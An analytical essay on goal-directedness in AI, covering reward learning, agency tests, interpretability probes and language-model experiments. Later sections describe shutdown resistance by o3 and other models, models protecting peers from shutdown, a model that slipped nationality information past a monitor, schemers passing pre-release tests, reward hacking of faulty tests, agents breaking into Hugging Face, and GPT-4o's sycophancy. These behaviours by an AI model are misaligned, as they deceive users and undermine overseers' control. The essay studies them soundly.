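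They summarised each program's choices by giving every object a score. If object A's score is *d* higher than B's, the program should choose A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*d*)),

which is 73 per cent when *d* is 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Twenty-four numbers thus capture most of a pattern that would otherwise take 276, which is the kind of compression that Dennett took as the mark of a real pattern.

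After the second round of training, the programs often still favoured features of the first object, even when those features had no part in the new goal. We therefore cannot tell what a program will pursue just from what its engineers last rewarded. Networks also differ in the kind of feature they learn. Brown and Young's programs usually favoured shape over colour, but a program that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

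### Whether reward is the goal

All these programs learned from reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that learning from reward does not necessarily make reward a program's goal. In his example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as one that recognises rubbish and makes the arm reach for it.

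Suppose the robot then learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But this gives it no motive to press the button now, because the training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none that favour pressing buttons. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network. We have to find out separately what the resulting network pursues.

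The permeable wall result supports his view. The critic's estimate of future reward was highest beside the wall, yet the actor ran on, so the program was not following its own estimate of reward. Other programs, such as MuZero, do choose moves by searching for those with the highest predicted reward, though their predictions may still be wrong in new conditions. A program that planned with the CoinRun critic's estimates would presumably stop at the wall and not look for the coin.

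Turner's argument also depends on what happens during training. If the robot presses the button by accident, the reward will strengthen whatever led to that. The training then fits the goal *make the reward go up* as well as *put rubbish in the bin*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly treats tampering with reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Turner gives a good reason not to assume that a program will learn this goal, but he does not show that no program could.

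Ashton and Franklin come closer to treating reward as evidence of desire. They use a legal definition on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that a program's reward function could plausibly provide the desire this definition requires. But that reasoning implies that the CoinRun program wanted the coin even though it ran past it. They argue more convincingly that the lack of a plan does not by itself show that a program has no intentions, since nothing in the definition requires planning and people who drive home by habit still intend to get home.

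### Formal tests of agency

Researchers have tried to turn these judgements into definitions that can be applied to any system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system does. A device follows a table that lists its response to each input, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour on the agent explanation and *D* is its probability on the device explanation, and both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

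P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

In a simplified example, a program can move in four directions and might be heading for any of four balloons. At each of ten junctions, it takes the only shortest route to the red balloon. If an agent picks the best move nine times in ten, this behaviour has a probability of ¼ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.09, under the agent explanation. If the ten junctions all look different, a device needs a separate entry for each. The probability that all ten entries point the right way by chance is ¼¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the agent explanation is much better supported. But if the junctions all look alike and the program turns left at each one, a single entry covers them all. The behaviour then has a probability of ¼ under the device explanation, about three times its probability under the agent explanation.

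This makes Bennett's contrast between one goal and a list of reflexes precise, and it allows for agents that do no planning. Orseau and colleagues note that a network trained to play the board game Go can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions of it are short.

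Langosco and colleagues used this test to define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that earns little reward but looks more like an agent's than a device's. They tried the test on artificial paths through a grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for a path that went reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that started from a new place and then mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large games such as CoinRun.

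Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test like this depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Alchian's travellers do not meet this definition, because none of them would change roads if the petrol were moved.

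Their example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right on ice. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these two figures swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches to the left is an agent, whereas a clockwork mouse that always turns right is not, even though turning right was the better choice at first.

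By this standard, a frozen CoinRun program is generally not an agent. If the controls were reversed, so that the command for "right" moved the character left, the program would keep giving the same command. But if the engineers retrained it with the reversed controls, it would learn to give the opposite command. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the program together with its training as an agent. They treat a thermostat and its designers the same way, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooling unit. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

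Whether we should count the training as part of the system depends on what we want to predict. We should include it if we want to know what engineers will get when they change the game and train a new program, but not if we want to know what an existing program will do in a changed game. Including it in the second case would be like expecting the drivers on the third road to turn off because the traffic as a whole was about to move.

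*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal. It considers policies that pursue the goal more or less consistently and are otherwise as random as possible, and measures how much better the best-fitting one predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can always see which of two ways leads to the cheese, and takes it 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 1 bit per choice, and the best-fitting policy gives a loss of *H*(0.8), or about 0.72 bits, so the mouse scores 0.28. It would score 1 if it always went towards the cheese and 0 if it chose at random.

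Any behaviour would get a perfect score if the goal could be "to do exactly this". The measure can avoid that by considering only goals about something other than the behaviour itself, such as where the mouse ends up. A goal's score also depends on the circumstances. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end would score equally well, and only levels with the coin elsewhere could distinguish them.

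### Why behaviour may not be enough

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that outward behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems. They prove that if a system always responds the same way to the same history, its behaviour is the only best policy for some goal in some environment.

A toy that steps left and right in turn, whatever happens, illustrates the idea. Suppose that each step of this pattern has an even chance of producing success, but a single step out of pattern makes success impossible. The toy will eventually succeed with probability one, whereas a system that followed the pattern for three steps and then broke it would fail one time in eight. The toy is therefore the perfect agent for this world, although nobody would think it was trying to do anything.

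Even random behaviour can be the best policy for a system with limited memory. Suppose a driver wants the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always leaves at an exit, he takes the first, and if he never leaves, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit to decide whether to leave, which gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the second.

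We chose the toy's world after seeing the behaviour, so it resembles the beliefs that Dennett invented for his lectern. Orseau and colleagues could reply that such a contrived goal should have a very low prior probability. That is reasonable, but it means that the behaviour supports a verdict only together with assumptions about which goals and environments are plausible. Two observers with different assumptions could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

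*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether changes in a system's internal state are consistent with the system holding beliefs about things it cannot observe directly and acting on those beliefs in the best way for some goal. This can rule out some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. But in a large network, researchers first have to find which numbers might represent beliefs, because they are not labelled.

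### A plan inside a Sokoban program

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The program had learned by reward over 250 million moves. Its engineers had not given it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

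Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a square's numbers what would happen there later in the game. One kind predicted the direction from which the character would next step onto the square, if at all. Another predicted which way the character would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

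Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target at the same time. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the character stand still for five moves, the predicted routes became more accurate, as would be expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

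The patterns the probes detected could still have been a by-product of some other process that chose the moves. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the program normally took, and a longer one. They then changed the network's numbers while it played. They added the pattern that the probes associated with "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the first step along the longer route to the square where that route began. An attempt counted as a success only if the program solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

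| Layer changed | Character took longer route | Same, with random patterns | Box took longer route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between sets, so some of those comparisons are rough, but the difference in the third layer is large for both kinds of route. When the researchers supplied only the first step of the longer route, the network filled in the rest and still finished the puzzle. This would be hard to explain if the added patterns had merely pushed the character in one direction.

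The Sokoban finding counts against the idea that a program trained this way must simply look up its moves. The network contains states that stand for future events and steer behaviour towards them, which comes close to the definition of a represented goal. The CoinRun program may not have had anything similar, since its network had no memory and "keep going right" needs no plan. The Sokoban network, by contrast, has a memory, performs several rounds of calculation before each move, and has a layout that matches the grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open how generally such programs learn to plan.

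Their experiment also changed the route but not the outcome, since every successful attempt ended with the boxes on the targets. The plan may therefore be to put boxes on targets, or to bring about some other outcome that always accompanied this in training. To find out which, researchers would need Sokoban levels that separate the two outcomes, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

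## Language models: experiments on whether they pursue goals

Unlike the Sokoban program, which learned to play from reward alone, the language models behind chatbots first learn from text, much of it by people writing about what they wanted. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that talks or acts as if it had a goal really has one.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the start of a document and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If the word that actually follows had a probability of *q*, the model's loss is

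−log₂ *q*

bits. That is 2 bits if *q* was a quarter and 1 bit if it was a half. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Nothing the model predicts changes the document, so at this stage it cannot do better by bringing anything about.

Predicting text well still requires information about people's aims. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. In a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

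In the second stage, engineers train the model with the same loss as before, but on sample conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. In the third stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely, as it did with the game-playing programs. This is the only stage in which the consequences of the model's own output shape the model.

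A model can talk fluently about having a goal because people and fictional characters do. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged that goal. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

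Suppose a model with a secret goal would complete the sentence by naming a secret goal 90 per cent of the time, and a model without one would do so 80 per cent of the time. If we initially thought the two equally likely, the answer would raise the probability of a secret goal only from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. The model's behaviour when its circumstances change and its internal workings are both potentially much better evidence.

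### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move one square at a time across a grid to a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from completely open to maze-like.

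The researchers compared the model's moves with the shortest routes. On the smallest grids 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7 per cent. Walls made more difference, since the model made no mistakes on open grids but chose an optimal move only 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes. A model that fails in a maze may be pursuing the goal incompetently, so these figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it lacks the skill or the goal.

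A better test was to change the grid without making it harder, by reflecting it, rotating it, transposing its rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A program that had only learned to head right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed once the goal was on the left.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. It made few unnecessary moves in this version, and three-quarters of them were towards the key. In a third version, one of two equally short routes passed over a useless key, and the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5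 per cent on matching grids with no key, but with only about a hundred pairs of attempts, that gap could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this. The program that hoarded keys in the chest game had learned to do so from reward in that game, whereas the language model seems to have been drawn to the key because of what people had written about other games.

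### What the researchers found inside

In the second half of the study, the researchers looked for a map of the grid in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. They trained probes to identify what was on each square from these numbers. They used activations from just before the model began to reason in words and just after it finished.

Before the reasoning, their best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It tended to mark several squares near the true goal as the goal, and it did poorly with walls, but even on the largest grids its best guess at the goal was on average less than two squares out. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly on grids where the more powerful one identified 75.7 per cent. This suggests that the network stores the map in a complicated form, although a more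 powerful probe can also compute more of the map itself.

If the model was acting on a blurred map, some of its mistakes should be good moves on that map. The researchers worked out the best moves on the grid the probe decoded and compared them with the model's moves.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
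|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the grid sizes, about 58 per cent of the mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a random mistake would also have fitted the map, which varies with the number of good routes the map allows.

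The table also raises a difficulty for the researchers, because at almost every density the real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. Someone who only wanted to predict the next move would usually do better to ignore the probe and assume that the model wants to reach the goal and has true beliefs, as Dennett recommends. The researchers think the decoded map does worse because it reduces an imprecise belief to a single location. When they let the map include several candidate locations, it accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates also makes any move more likely to count as a good one.

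They also tried to read the model's plan. A decoder had to predict the model's next ten moves at once, so it could not use its early predictions to guess the later ones. After the reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.5 per cent before it. Readings from before the reasoning were better for longer stretches, giving the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time. The reasoning seems to have made the immediate choice clearer but the longer route and the map harder to recover.

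The 7.3 per cent success rate for five-move predictions is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing, but much of the difference could arise because routes tend to run in straight lines. If a traveller repeated its previous move 70 per cent of the time, guessing the first move at random and then predicting no turns would get all five moves right about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The next-move results are therefore stronger evidence of planning than the five-move ones.

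The editing experiments were the weakest part. When Bush and colleagues changed a few numbers in the Sokoban network, the program took a different route. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid whose goal or starting point had moved, and the model's choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once and at particular places in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where their probes had read the map had no effect. The map is therefore in the activations, but they have not shown that the part they read steers the model. They say the causal link remains open, and they tested only one model in a small, fully visible world.

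The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt. The results support the claim that the model represents, roughly, an outcome it has been told to reach, and that its behaviour usually serves that outcome. They don't show whether it would pursue anything nobody had asked for.

### Working past a shutdown notice

In 2025 a set of experiments seemed to show language models pursuing goals. The research group Palisade Research gave models some simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that the computer they were running on would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's account of the work, reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The paper relates this result to an old prediction that capable AI systems would prevent their own shutdown to achieve their objectives.

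The newsletter Import AI (2025) said that increasingly smart systems "really want to preserve themselves". It also reported that all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied when prompted to allow the shutdown, while some OpenAI models still did not.

Google DeepMind then repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems, the model stopped resisting.

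At least three aims could explain the original behaviour, and they make different predictions when the situation changes.

| Situation | Aim: keep running | Aim: finish the problems | Aim: obey whichever instruction ranks highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the problems, and the ranking is unclear | Resists | Resists | May resist |
| The same, but the prompt ranks shutdown first | Resists | Resists | Complies |
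| No problems are left | Resists | Complies | Complies |

The re-test created the second situation, and the model complied. This counts against a strong aim of either of the first two kinds, but the model could have had a weak one that the clear instruction overrode. A critic made this point in the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suggesting that the model sees that avoiding shutdown would be useful for many goals but doesn't consider this reason enough to disobey.

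According to the reply, a model may resist shutdown either because it would stop the model finishing its assigned task, or because training has left the model with a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The first explanation is enough to account for the experiment's result, although the experiment can't rule out the second. The third situation in the table would help to tell them apart, because a model with no work left has no task for shutdown to interrupt.

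*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later and much larger study, leans towards the first explanation, as its title suggests. It covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance varied widely between models and depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply follow the highest-ranking instruction, since developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user.

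According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models in that study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time, where resisting meant managing to answer further questions after the notice. The paper accepts this as some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but objects that continuing with a maths exercise does no significant harm, so the study does not show what models would do when more was at stake. It adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

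An observer could accurately report either that models resist shutdown nine times in ten or that a model does not resist at all. The rates differ because the models and the instructions in their prompts differ, and neither rate measures how much a model wants to survive.

### Reflexes, roles and apes

Similar doubts arise about deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale that biologists devised for animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes.

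Their hardest animal case is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. This is the same kind of test as putting a marble in the cuckoo's nest.

Smith and colleagues describe a model whose behaviour raises the same doubt. Researchers trained it by reward to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this to conceal the information. Given how narrow the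 training was, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some nationalities, with no aim of deceiving anyone. They recommend changing the model's beliefs through the prompt and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

In 2025 the psychologist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too much to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and they see the same dangers in the AI research. The comparison is a good reason to use control conditions. It does not show that the answer will be the same for AI, since researchers can rerun a model thousands of times with one sentence altered, which nobody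 could do with a chimpanzee.

In a more recent experiment, reported by Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. The researchers mentioned two possible explanations, a general aversion to harming other agents "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Fortune also suggests that the models were reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people often protect those they care about. The results don't settle which explanation is right, because that would require a case in which a model imitating a sympathetic human character would behave differently from one that wanted to protect its peers.

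Investigators of real incidents face the same problem. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

### Different motives with the same training record

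The CoinRun program showed that reward can't separate two motives that lead to the same actions in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* to compare the motives a highly trained model might end up with. They treat a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns". Each pattern is a computation that makes some actions more likely and that reward can strengthen, like the ones for recognising rubbish in Turner's robot.

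A model that writes programs might earn a point for each automated test they pass. Good actions lead to points, points lead to influence over what the finished model does, and that influence leads to effects in the world. Mallen and Shlegeris sort motives by their place in this chain.

A reward-seeker wants the points themselves. A schemer wants a long-term outcome, such as maximizing the number of paperclips in the distant future, and collects points because a model that scores badly will never have the influence it needs. The remaining possibility is a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives. One part might want tests to pass and another might want code to look tidy, and together these could score as well as a reward-seeker.

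All three would behave identically throughout an ideal training run. The developers could then test the model by credibly offering it a large reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even though the developers would then retrain it. A competent schemer would decline, because it wants them to release it. After release, Mallen and Shlegeris expect reward-seekers to keep following nearby incentives, and schemers to seek lasting power, which is useful for almost any long-term aim. A patchwork might behave much as it did in training, or very differently, depending on what it contains.

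When tests contain mistakes, training will tend to favour a model whose goal is to pass them over one whose goal is to write correct code, even though the developers would prefer the second. If three tests in every hundred are faulty, the model that aims for correct code will score 97%, while the other will score 100% by satisfying the faulty tests too.

This is goal misgeneralisation with more elaborate goals. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to produce whichever motive scores best. Many current models probably finish training without trying tricks that would have earned more reward, so training could not reinforce those tricks, and the models' behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Developers also test models before release and may discard one that looks too eager for reward. This selection works against reward-seekers, but it could favour a schemer good enough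 to pass the tests.

They give several conflicting reasons for expecting one motive more than another. A single general motive may take up less of the network than a long list of narrow ones, and it will cope better with unfamiliar tasks. Narrow motives are faster, because the model doesn't have to work out how passing a test serves a distant goal. Some people argue that scheming is more likely because many different long-term aims would lead to it. A reader of the post objected that counting the possibilities proves nothing unless we know which ones a network tends to learn. The objection is sound, because there are also countless ways to fit data badly, and networks don't usually find them.

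Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" to mean only a way of modelling a system's inputs and outputs, and they make no claim about mechanisms shaped like beliefs or desires. Motives in this sense are as-if goals. They also note that a large enough collection of narrow motives would fit any behaviour, which is the problem of Dennett's lectern again.

Mallen acknowledges that the model has a large gap. It leaves out AI systems reflecting on their own aims and revising them, which he says may turn out to be the main influence on what such systems want. It also omits most cultural change. If many copies of an AI system can write to a shared memory, an idea may spread because other copies take it up, regardless of what training rewarded. Mallen compares this with humans, whose motives are shaped heavily by culture as well as by natural selection. He expects culture to shape AI systems' motives too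 once they are stable enough to pass ideas on, but thinks they currently tend to lose coherence over very long tasks.

### The model or the character

If pre-training teaches a network to write many characters, a chatbot's apparent goals may belong to one of them rather than to the network. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we should understand chatbots as playing roles. Marks and colleagues cite that work as a source for their more detailed version, in which later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the network can portray. They think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as we say that David wanted the job.

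The best evidence for the view that training shifts a network's estimate of who is speaking comes from a surprising side effect of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers did not have this effect. The difference is hard to explain by looking only at which outputs the training strengthened. It would make sense on this view, because someone who slips flaws into your code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them on request is only being helpful.

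Researchers have also found a feature inside one OpenAI model that became more active after this kind of training. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The bad behaviour increased when researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they set out a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien actor who plays the part for private reasons and might one day stop. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping people engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a conversation flagged. The switching would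 promote engagement even if none of the characters cared about it, much as the traffic in Alchian's example served the petrol stations although no driver was looking for one.

In a coin-tossing experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and breaks off at "it came up". One task was a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was plainly harmful. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It gave "heads", which led to the puzzle, a probability of 88 per cent, and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty variations, it consistently favoured the side that led to the preferred task. The base model it was trained from usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

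The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This fits badly with a network that only portrays characters faithfully, because such a network would give both results of a fair coin flip the same probability. But training may simply have made the network less likely to produce any text that leads towards harmful material, which would not require the network to have an aim of its own. When the researchers gave another trained Claude model a request for a poem about cats without the usual layout of a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file and showed no sign of wanting to help anyone.

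Smith and colleagues point out that role-play also makes experiments harder to interpret. To get examples of deception, researchers often tell a model to play someone with a reason to lie. If the model lies, it may be trying to create a false belief, or it may be following an instruction to write a liar's lines, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear which. The distinction may matter less once the model can act, since a model told to play a thief can take real money if it has access to a bank account. But it still matters for predicting what the model will do when the instruction to play the part is removed.

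### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no experiment can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen to describe it.

Their main argument against behavioural tests is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some protein, or to stop another mouse from having it. Each time an experiment separates two of these possibilities, more remain. They also imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese, much like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. Every route is then equally good, so a measure based on the best route can't distinguish searching from wandering. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to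 do, and the calculations soon become impossible.

They argue that looking inside a system does not help identify its goal, because two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may in fact be finding cheese. In support, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

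The experiment is weaker than the arguments. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used, although two kinds gave the same result. It is also easier to find out what a network does by giving it a few examples to sort than by reading its raw numbers. Researchers have learned more from recordings of a network's activity while it works, like those from the Sokoban program.

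Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail proves less than they want. We can never exclude every finer description of what a mouse is after, just as no ruler distinguishes every pair of lengths, but it doesn't follow that the coarser distinctions depend on the observer. Anyone who moved the coin in CoinRun would have seen the program run past it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that researchers who state their assumptions could keep using such measures as rough tools, but would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

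List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also starts from Dennett's stance but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks Dennett is wrong to define agency as successful interpretation, which List treats only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On his view, if we can't explain what a system does without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have good reason to think it is an agent, just as the success of theories of gravity is a reason to believe in gravity.

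A critic may object that attributing goals to a language model is only a convenient way of talking, because there is really just an algorithm. List replies that people are also made of parts that want nothing, and that a description of someone's neurons doesn't make it false that she voted for a party because she liked its policies, since the two descriptions belong to different levels. He also answers the objection that chatbots contradict themselves too readily to have beliefs. Training a system to predict text may produce belief-like states as a by-product, he argues, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He regards whether this has happened as largely an empirical question.

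On List's account, it would also help to test whether an agent's intentions control its actions. An intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. The editing experiments test something close to this, and so far they give better evidence of such control in the Sokoban program than in the language model on the grid.

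Others hold positions between these two. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach chatbots through interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they make sense of. David Chalmers speaks instead of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and leaves open whether it also has real ones. This lets researchers discuss a chatbot's quasi-desires without first agreeing on whether it has a mind, but the shutdown experiments show that they will still disagree about which quasi-desires it has.

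That disagreement is also a difficulty for List. We may be unable to explain a model's behaviour without attributing some aim to it, even though several different aims would explain it equally well. We would then have evidence that the model is an agent without knowing which aim it has.

Language models raise a second difficulty that chess computers and voters do not. To predict how the story about Linda ends, we have to attribute an ambition to David, because we could not predict it from the physics of ink or the grammar of English. If needing an attribution to make a prediction were evidence of a real agent, David would count as one. List could answer that the explanation is really about the author, who has aims and uses David to carry them out. But we don't know whether a chatbot's character has anything like an author behind it. Unlike David, who can do nothing outside his story, an Assistant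 with access to a computer can delete somebody's files, and whoever gives it that access has to predict whether it will.

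## Chatbots kept or withdrawn because of their users

Selection continues after a language model is trained. Companies test several versions and release some, users prefer some of these to others, and companies then decide which to keep. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which joined ChatGPT in May 2024, is a well-documented example. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other, excluding the original.

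### An update that users liked too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and combines the scores. For this update it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

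The weight given to each signal can determine which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.69. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training will make flattery more common although no engineer asked for it.

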